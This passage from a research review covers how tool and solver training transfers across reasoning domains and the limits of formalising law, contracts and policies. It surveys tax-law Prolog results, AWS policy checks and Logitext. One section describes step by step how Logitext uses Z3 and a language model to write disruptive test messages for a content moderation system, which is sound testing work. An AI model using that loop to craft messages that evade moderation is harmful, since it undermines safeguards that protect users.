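| 4B, after training | 58.5% | 71.3% | +12.8 |
| 30B, before training | 65.9% | 58.0% | −7.9 |
| 30B, after training | 71.0% | 82.5% | +11.5 |

Access to tools lowered the models' scores before training and raised them afterwards. Training also raised the scores without tools by four or five points, so some of the improvement was in general reasoning. The drop before training is odd, because the models hardly ever called Python then. Cheng and colleagues think the instructions about tools disrupted the models' usual reasoning.

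The training had used only mathematics, but they then tested the models on other subjects. The 4B model's score rose from 27.5% to 42.0% on FrontierScience, which involves scientific calculation, from 64.4% to 68.8% on GPQA, and from 51.4% to 55.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The 30B model gained 8.1, 4.2 and 11.7 points on these tests, respectively.

These figures compare the untrained model without tools to the trained model with them, leaving out the untrained model with tools and the trained model without them. If the pattern in mathematics also holds in science, tools alone would not have helped, and most of the gain comes from learning to use them. The gains fit that explanation, since the 4B model improved less than a third as much on GPQA, which depends heavily on knowledge, as on FrontierScience.

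The study also shows how tool training can damage other skills. When the 4B model imitated only examples that used tools, its score without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It still wrote programs that nothing could run, made up their output and continued from there. Adding examples of reasoning in prose brought the score back to 49.0%, and later training raised it above the starting point.

### Training without tools

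If models trained without tools transferred just as well, the tool would explain little of the transfer. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) introduced a library of programs that generate more than 100 kinds of reasoning task and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B without tools on one category of task at a time and tested it on other categories.

Training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra scores from 23.8% to 52.9% and geometry scores from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on logic raised scores by 13 points on pattern recognition and 9 on graph problems, but lowered them by just under a point on games. The experiments did not test whether training on other tasks improves logic. The model also learned the answer format early in training, so jumps like the one in geometry may partly come from writing answers in a readable format.

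Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, tested transfer between four subjects, again without tools. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on 5,000 problems from each subject and measured the gain in all four. The logic problems were about liars and truth-tellers, and the puzzles came from Enigmata's generators.

| Trained on | Gain in maths | Gain in science | Gain in logic | Gain in puzzles |
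|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The model's mathematics scores improved whichever kind of problem it trained on. Training on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers helped almost as much as training on mathematics, which suggests that the model already had the ability and only needed practice in producing answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had seen a lot of mathematics in its original training. Better formatting probably also contributed to the gains, because the model started at around 10% on GPQA, a science test where guessing among four options would score 25%.

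Training on other subjects barely changed scores on logic and puzzles. Even training on logic problems written in prose, such as working out who is lying, raised the score on puzzles such as sudoku only from 2.8% to 6.2%.

SAT-RL's gains on Enigmata were far larger, plausibly because a model with a solver can reuse the same few steps and leave the search to Z3, instead of needing a new way of searching for each type of puzzle. But Sun and Meel also used a newer and larger model and trained it on more types of problem. None of these studies included the direct test, which would be to train one model on the same logic problems with and without a solver and compare the two versions on new classes of problem.

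### What carries over

Skill transfers most clearly in the mechanics of calling a tool. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, trained models both to write small Python functions and to use them. During training, the model wrote a function from four solved examples, and a separate, periodically updated copy of the model had to call it to answer 16 harder questions. The copy saw only a description of the function's inputs, so a vague description lowered the model's reward. After this training, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 43.3% to 55.8% on a separate test of calling functions that other people had written. A 4B model improved less, from 45.1% to 48.6%.

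Models can also learn when to call a tool. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the untrained 30B model tried to count a set of patterns by reasoning in prose and got 75.625, which can't be a count because it isn't a whole number. It then called Python once, but wrote the same mistaken assumptions into the program, which rounded the result down to 75. After training, the model calculated intermediate results as it went and reached the right answer, 88.

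The model's checking of its own work also carries over. In one of SAT-RL's Enigmata puzzles, the model had to place stars on a grid so that none touched and every row and column had one. Its first program accidentally banned stars from every square, and the solver found no solution. According to the puzzle text, a solution existed, so the model took this as a sign that it had made a mistake and rewrote the constraints correctly. The puzzle resembles the queens problem in the worked examples, but the model still had to interpret the solver's output differently than it usually had on SAT-Bench, where "unsatisfiable" is often the correct answer.

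How a model learns these habits affects how widely they transfer to other problems. Tam and colleagues compared their method with a version of ReTool that only imitated a larger model's use of code. They trained on 13 Reasoning Gym tasks and tested on 10 others.

| Qwen3-4B | Practised tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, no tools | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Imitation (ReTool) | 92.2% | 63.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2% | 79.9% |
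| CRAFT, no training | 74.1% | 76.5% |

The two sets of tasks were about equally hard for the model when it answered in prose. Imitation added 34 points on the practised tasks but less than 8 on the new ones, while reinforcement learning added 27 and 24. The methods also differed in whether the model wrote reusable functions, so imitation may not be the only reason for the smaller gain on new tasks. The contrast agrees with what Guan and colleagues found when models had to switch optimisation solvers. Training is not the only way to get this benefit, since CRAFT, a system that builds a library of functions through prompts alone, came within four points of the trained model on the new tasks.

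Imitation is still useful at the start of training, as SAT-RL showed. Cheng and colleagues found that how long it lasts matters. After one pass through the examples, their 30B model called tools often but with little benefit, and after 16 it had begun to copy its teacher's quirks. Reinforcement learning broke down from both starting points but worked after eight passes.

Training with tools on one kind of problem can help on another, but it can also lead a model to use the tools where they don't suit the problem. *OpenVisTool* (2026) reports on a model trained to inspect images with tools such as cropping. Training on computer screens alone raised its score at finding small details in other images by 14.1 points, but repeated cropping made it worse at tasks that require looking at a whole page. Training with a solver could have a similar drawback if a model learned to formalise everything,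 including questions like those in EntailmentBank, where GPT-4o did far better in prose.

There is much less evidence that models transfer the skill of reading an unfamiliar problem correctly. SAT-Bench states every condition explicitly, so it gives a model little practice at this. Guan and colleagues' model made almost as many errors in the constraints after training as before, even on optimisation problems similar to those it was trained on.

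## Domains that resist formalisation

Every problem discussed so far has a correct formal version, even if the model failed to write it. A logic grid has a correct set of constraints, and so does a factory optimisation problem. For other problems, a correct version may not exist, or people may be unable to agree on it or recognise it.

### Five obstacles

Some words have no sharp limits. Suppose a court must decide whether a driver took reasonable care in fog. A programmer could write "speed below 50 km/h", and a solver could apply it, but that would be a new rule, because the standard of reasonable care sets no speed. A better model might predict the court's decision more accurately, but it couldn't find an exact limit, because the standard has none. A richer formal language could express care as a degree between 0 and 1, but someone would still have to choose the degrees. New judgments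 help a little, since each settles a few more cases.

Other questions have a clear answer that depends on knowledge the text leaves out. One contract in *Know Your Limits* protects information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would conclude that this includes spoken information, but a solver can't do so until someone adds the premise that speaking is a way of disclosing. A better model or a person who knows the field can often supply the premise. A richer formal language would help little, because the premise is easy to write once someone has thought of it. He and Wang attribute some of the failures on EntailmentBank to such unstated rules.

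People can disagree about an objective even when it is stated precisely. Szeider's "fair" timetable could minimise the largest number of early starts any teacher has, or it could give parents the fewest. Either takes a few lines in an algebraic modelling language, so better translation would not settle which to use. *Metis AI* (2026) lists fairness among the concepts that the philosopher W. B. Gallie called "essentially contested", meaning that people permanently and legitimately disagree about how to apply them. More information can help someone who doesn't yet know what they want. For example, a head teacher who sees three draft timetables may realise that late finishes matter more than early starts. But if the staff disagree, they need a vote or a person with the authority to decide.

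Some facts have to come from observation. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that uses an SMT solver to check chatbot answers against written policies. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the service might accept a student's claim that a fake doctor's note allows late homework if the formal policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. Adding the variable takes one line, but someone still has to find out whether the note is fake. A better model could help if the evidence is in a document or photograph, but otherwise only new information will help.

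*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) tested whether systems changed the statutes they applied when the facts of a legal case were altered. The best system, which included formal reasoning, scored 62.56%, and its errors came mainly from extracting the facts.

Finally, people may not be able to tell whether a formal version matches what they meant. An access control policy, which sets out who may do what in a cloud system, is already formal, yet administrators often struggle to tell whether it permits exactly what they intend. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that describes the permitted requests in readable form and rejects descriptions that are too inaccurate. In the hardest part of a user study, it raised people's accuracy at reviewing policy changes from 39%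 to 93%. Readable descriptions can therefore greatly reduce this obstacle without a better translator or a richer formal language, as long as the reviewer knows what the policy should permit.

### Open texture

Law has all five obstacles, though some legal passages read almost like code. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the uncertainty that remains at the edges of any general rule. His best-known example, which Heydari and Leowald (2026) discuss in *Closing the Loop*, is a ban on vehicles in a park. A car clearly falls within the rule's core of settled meaning. A bicycle, a toy car or a tank on a war memorial falls in what Hart called the penumbra, where a judge has to use discretion.

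A solver can easily apply the rule "if *x* is a vehicle, *x* is banned", but it needs the list of vehicles as input. Adding a definition doesn't remove the problem, because the definition also contains vague words. Legal meanings can also differ greatly from ordinary ones. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) mentions, for example, that bees are sometimes legally fish.

Earlier rulings can narrow the uncertainty. Heydari and Leowald describe an account by the philosopher John Horty in which a ruling ranks the reasons for and against a decision. Suppose a court has banned mopeds because their dangerous speed outweighs their recreational use. The same ranking then has these effects:

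- A motorised scooter is just as dangerous, so the court must ban it.
- A child's tricycle offers only the recreational reason, so the court may not ban it.
- An ambulance brings in a new reason, its emergency function, so the court can decide either way, and its decision extends the ranking.

A program can store such a ranking and apply it. Heydari and Leowald expect fewer cases to remain open as the number of rulings grows. That is plausible, but someone must still judge whether the scooter is dangerous enough for the earlier ruling to apply, so some of the vagueness in "vehicle" is now in "dangerous".

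Heydari and Leowald therefore propose two levels of guarantee. For deadlines, tax calculations and similar questions, a program would prove that the result follows from the formalised rules. For questions that need judgement, it would prove only that the argument includes every required step and links the steps validly, so lawyers could still dispute the premises.

### Turning statutes into programs

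Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, lets a programmer write a general rule together with its exceptions. If two exceptions apply at once, the program reports a conflict, and if no rule applies, it reports a gap. According to Heydari and Leowald, writing the law in Catala exposed a bug in the software France's family-benefits agency was using. They also cite a test in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala. Of the resulting code, 88.8% was syntactically valid, but that figure doesn't measure how much of it stated the law correctly.

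Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, measured whether the results were right. They used nine sections of US federal tax law and 100 invented cases, each asking how much tax a person owes. The models either calculated the tax in prose or wrote the rules and facts in Prolog. If the program failed to run within ten seconds, the system gave no answer. The table shows the number of cases for four of the nine models:

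| Model | Prose, right | Prose, wrong | Prolog, right | Prolog, wrong | Prolog, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 24 | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| o3 | 56 | 44 | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 26 | 38 | 10 | 52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 52 | 39 | 31 | 30 |

With Prolog, o3 got more cases right and the other eight models got fewer. But the four models in the table made fewer mistakes with it, which matters if a wrong tax return costs more than no return. Jurayj and colleagues estimated the average cost of errors per case, counting overpaid tax, penalties for large underpayments, and $270 for each case the system left to a person. For o3, Prolog cut this cost from about $6,400 to $47. For GPT-5, the cost fell from $299 to $123, though the uncertainty is large.

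However, a model can abstain without a solver. When DeepSeek-R1 answered twice in prose and abstained if the answers differed, its cost was $94, compared with $250 for Prolog.

This law is also unusually easy to formalise, because the dataset's designers edited the statutes to remove ambiguity. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020), which introduced the dataset, describes a hand-written Prolog program that answers every case correctly. The program can treat words that the statutes do not define as basic facts. If a statute mentioned marriage without defining it, for example, the program would be given the fact that two people are married. The perfect score therefore shows that a program can apply these rules when given such facts, but not that it can decide where an undefined word applies.

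### Contracts and unstated assumptions

*Know Your Limits* tested five models on language from real non-disclosure agreements. The models had to decide whether a statement follows from a contract clause, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). They either answered in prose or wrote formulas for the Z3 solver, with up to three rounds of repairs.

| Model | Prose | With Z3 | Unusable Z3 programs |
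|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Claude gained 11 points with the solver, and the other four models lost between 6 and 23. Code that never worked explains only part of the losses. When DeepSeek produced a usable program, the result was right only 59% of the time.

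Claude improved because the solver stopped it from reading too much into the contracts. When reasoning in prose, it labelled neutral statements as following from the clause in 20.3% of all examples, compared with 3.9% when using Z3. But the researchers had relabelled the data to match a solver's strict definition of entailment. They changed 89 labels to "neutral", mostly because the conclusion needed an unstated assumption, and only 18 from "neutral" to something else. Under the original labels, which reflected how people interpret contracts, the solver's strictness would have looked worse.

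Readers often cannot tell which assumptions they may make. Two trained annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed from the contract or was neutral. The models sometimes wrote formulas containing obligations and permissions that the contract did not mention.

*Know Your Limits* suggests using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a verdict, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. This would show what knowledge is missing, and the lawyer would have to review only a few assumptions.

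Without such a review, errors can go unnoticed even by the people testing the system. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes using a model from January 2024 to translate short legal statements. Three of the translations had silent errors that were noticed only during work on the paper. In one, the check returned "true" whatever the facts. Newer models translate better, but the example shows that a wrong legal formula can look plausible.

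### A commercial policy checker

The AWS service works on company policies, which are usually clearer than statutes. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works. Language models translate a policy into formal rules once, and experts can then inspect, test and correct the rules. To check a chatbot's answer, several models translate it separately, and a solver compares the translations. If enough agree, the solver tests whether the answer follows from the rules.

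In one example, a chatbot wrongly tells a senior that $35.40 isn't enough for park admission in the low season. Admission comes to $35.75 with the 40% senior discount, a processing fee and tax, but visitors can also buy credits for 60 cents each that are worth a dollar at the gate. Using credits lowers the discount to 25% but still brings the total down to $35.34. The solver found this combination, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

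An and colleagues compared the service with language models acting as judges, on 1,689 decisions about whether a statement follows from a policy:

| Checker | Soundness | Valid statements approved | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 94.4% |
| AWS service, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 92.7% |

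Soundness here is one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, so a checker that rejected everything would score 100%. The service came close to rejecting everything. It approved only 179 statements, 10 of them wrongly. Its approvals were only slightly more likely to be right than Claude's, and Claude approved more than three times as many valid statements.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". In this test, the strictest version classified 42.4% of the statements correctly, because it rejected so many valid ones. The advertised figure may come from other data, but accuracy is a different measure from soundness.

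AWS's technical documentation, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, explains that the solver's result is reliable only if the translation is correct. AWS also says automated reasoning is unsuitable for subjective decisions that require human judgement.

### Leaving vague conditions as text

Defenders of solvers can reply that a document doesn't have to be fully formal. A rule may join vague conditions with a clear "and" or "or", and only those connectives need formal logic. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, February 2026) introduced Logitext, which takes this approach.

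One of their examples is a content moderation policy. In simplified form, it has five conditions:

- *C*1: the message is about a group
- *C*2: ethnicity, nationality or a similar trait defines the group
- *C*3: the message shows bias
- *C*4: the message relates to violence
- *C*5: the message relates to genocide

disruptive = *C*1 and *C*2 and (*C*3 or *C*4 or *C*5)

Oh and colleagues mark and name each condition in the policy but leave its wording as ordinary text, writing only the last line as logic. To classify a message, the language model labels each condition true or false, and the formula then gives the verdict. For "Americans love ice cream", the first two conditions are true and the others are presumably false, so the message is not disruptive.

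Logitext can also write messages to test a moderation system. Suppose the task is to write a disruptive message without violence or genocide:

1. Z3 looks for truth values that satisfy the formula with *C*4 and *C*5 false. The only option is to make the other three conditions true.
2. The language model writes a message to fit those values.
3. The model judges each condition in its own message and compares the results with the values from Z3.
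4. If any differ, the model revises the message, using a list of the conditions that failed.
5. If it still fails after a set number of revisions, Logitext rules out that combination and Z3 looks for another.

The solver helps more with writing text than with classifying it. Once the model has judged every condition, one line of Python can compute the verdict. But a policy with 22 conditions has about four million combinations of truth values, and Z3 can list the ones that satisfy the policy. Without the solver, GPT-5 missed more than 99% of the satisfying combinations. Logitext also produced valid messages reliably with the much smaller GPT-5 nano.

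In classification, the results were mixed. On the five content moderation policies, Logitext with GPT-4o was more accurate than a prompt with worked examples, but the test had only 12 messages per policy. It did worse on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, and better on Super-NaturalInstructions, a broad set of language tasks. Oh and colleagues then reran five tasks from each of these two collections with more examples, but not the content moderation tests. These are the averages over the five tasks:

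| Benchmark | Prompt with examples | Model writes Z3 code | Logitext | Tasks where Logitext beat the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 61.2% | 29.4% | 59.2% | 4 of 5 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 67.6% | 51.2% | 64.2% | 3 of 5 |

Logitext scored higher than the prompt on most tasks but had a lower average on both benchmarks, because its losses were larger than its gains. On a supply-chain certification task, it scored 33%, compared with 72% for the prompt. In the first round of tests, some errors arose because the model misjudged a single condition, although it gave the right answer when given the whole text at once. Others arose because the annotation treated a list of examples as a list of requirements.

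Logitext did far better than having the model write Z3 code. But the code-writing model had to work out the logical structure by itself, while Logitext started from an annotated document, so the comparison doesn't show how much the division of labour helped.

### What the solver still guarantees

With Logitext, the solver guarantees only that the verdict follows from the model's judgements and the formula. If the formula is right and the model misjudges condition *i* with probability *e*ᵢ, then

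chance of a wrong verdict ≤ *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ

If each of five conditions has a 2% error rate, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 10%, even if the errors are related. In practice the chance is often lower, because some errors don't affect the verdict. For example, if a message is violent, it doesn't matter if the model wrongly judges that it also shows bias. When Oh and colleagues examined one policy with a small model, the model misjudged at least one condition for most messages, but these errors did not necessarily change the verdict.

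They also found that the model usually judged a given condition the same way every time, whether right or wrong. Asking it repeatedly would therefore correct few mistakes, but rewording a condition that it consistently misreads might help. People may disagree about what counts as a mistake for a vague condition such as "insensitive remarks", so the error rate depends on whose judgement is the standard.

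A negative result is even weaker because Logitext, unlike an ordinary SMT solver, can return "unsatisfiable" when a solution exists. This can happen if it ruled out a combination only because the model failed to write a suitable message.

*Position* (2026), which argues for symbolic checking, points out that a guarantee becomes probabilistic once a learned model acts as the judge. Mazza and Levi (2026) say that in *SCOPE* they gave up formal guarantees to handle "policies no solver accepts". Their system uses small models to answer narrow questions about a policy and ordinary Python to combine the answers, because real policies often require counting, or questions that depend on earlier answers. A stronger model writes test cases in which the program might depart from the policy, and the system revises the program to fit them. They report that *SCOPE* had the highest average accuracy of the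 methods they compared on four policy tasks. Partial formalisation can therefore be useful, but for classification much of its benefit may come from breaking up the question rather than from a solver.

### From easy to hard

The scores below come from different models and tests, so they aren't enough to rank the domains. The ranking instead depends on which obstacles each domain has and whether anything could remove them, and it is an inference even where the scores are measurements.

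| Domain, from easy to hard | Main obstacle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logic grids | Occasional translation errors | Measured: 97.9% solved by the best system |
| Theorems in well-defined terms | Experts must check the statement | Inferred: no reliable accuracy figure |
| Textbook optimisation | Missed constraints | Measured: 78.8% on average |
| Industrial optimisation | Many details, few people able to check them | Measured: 39.1% at best |
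| Tax rules without ambiguity | Long, interacting rules | Measured: 75 of 100 cases at best |
| Short arguments in everyday English | Unstated background | Measured: 77.5% on average |
| Contracts | Disagreement about what to assume | Measured: 42.1% to 74.5% |
| Content moderation | Vague conditions | Partly measured: small tests of partial formalisation |
| "Reasonable care" | Open texture and disputed facts | Inferred |
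| "A fair timetable" | No agreed objective | Inferred |

In the first five domains, a correct formal version usually exists, so better models and better checking should keep raising the scores. For everyday arguments and contracts, someone must also decide which unstated facts to include. In the last three domains, translation alone can't produce a complete formal version, because people have not settled what the words or the goal should mean.

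A domain can become easier to formalise if people settle those questions. If a school's staff voted to define a fair timetable as one that minimises the largest number of early starts given to any one person, drawing it up would become an ordinary optimisation problem.
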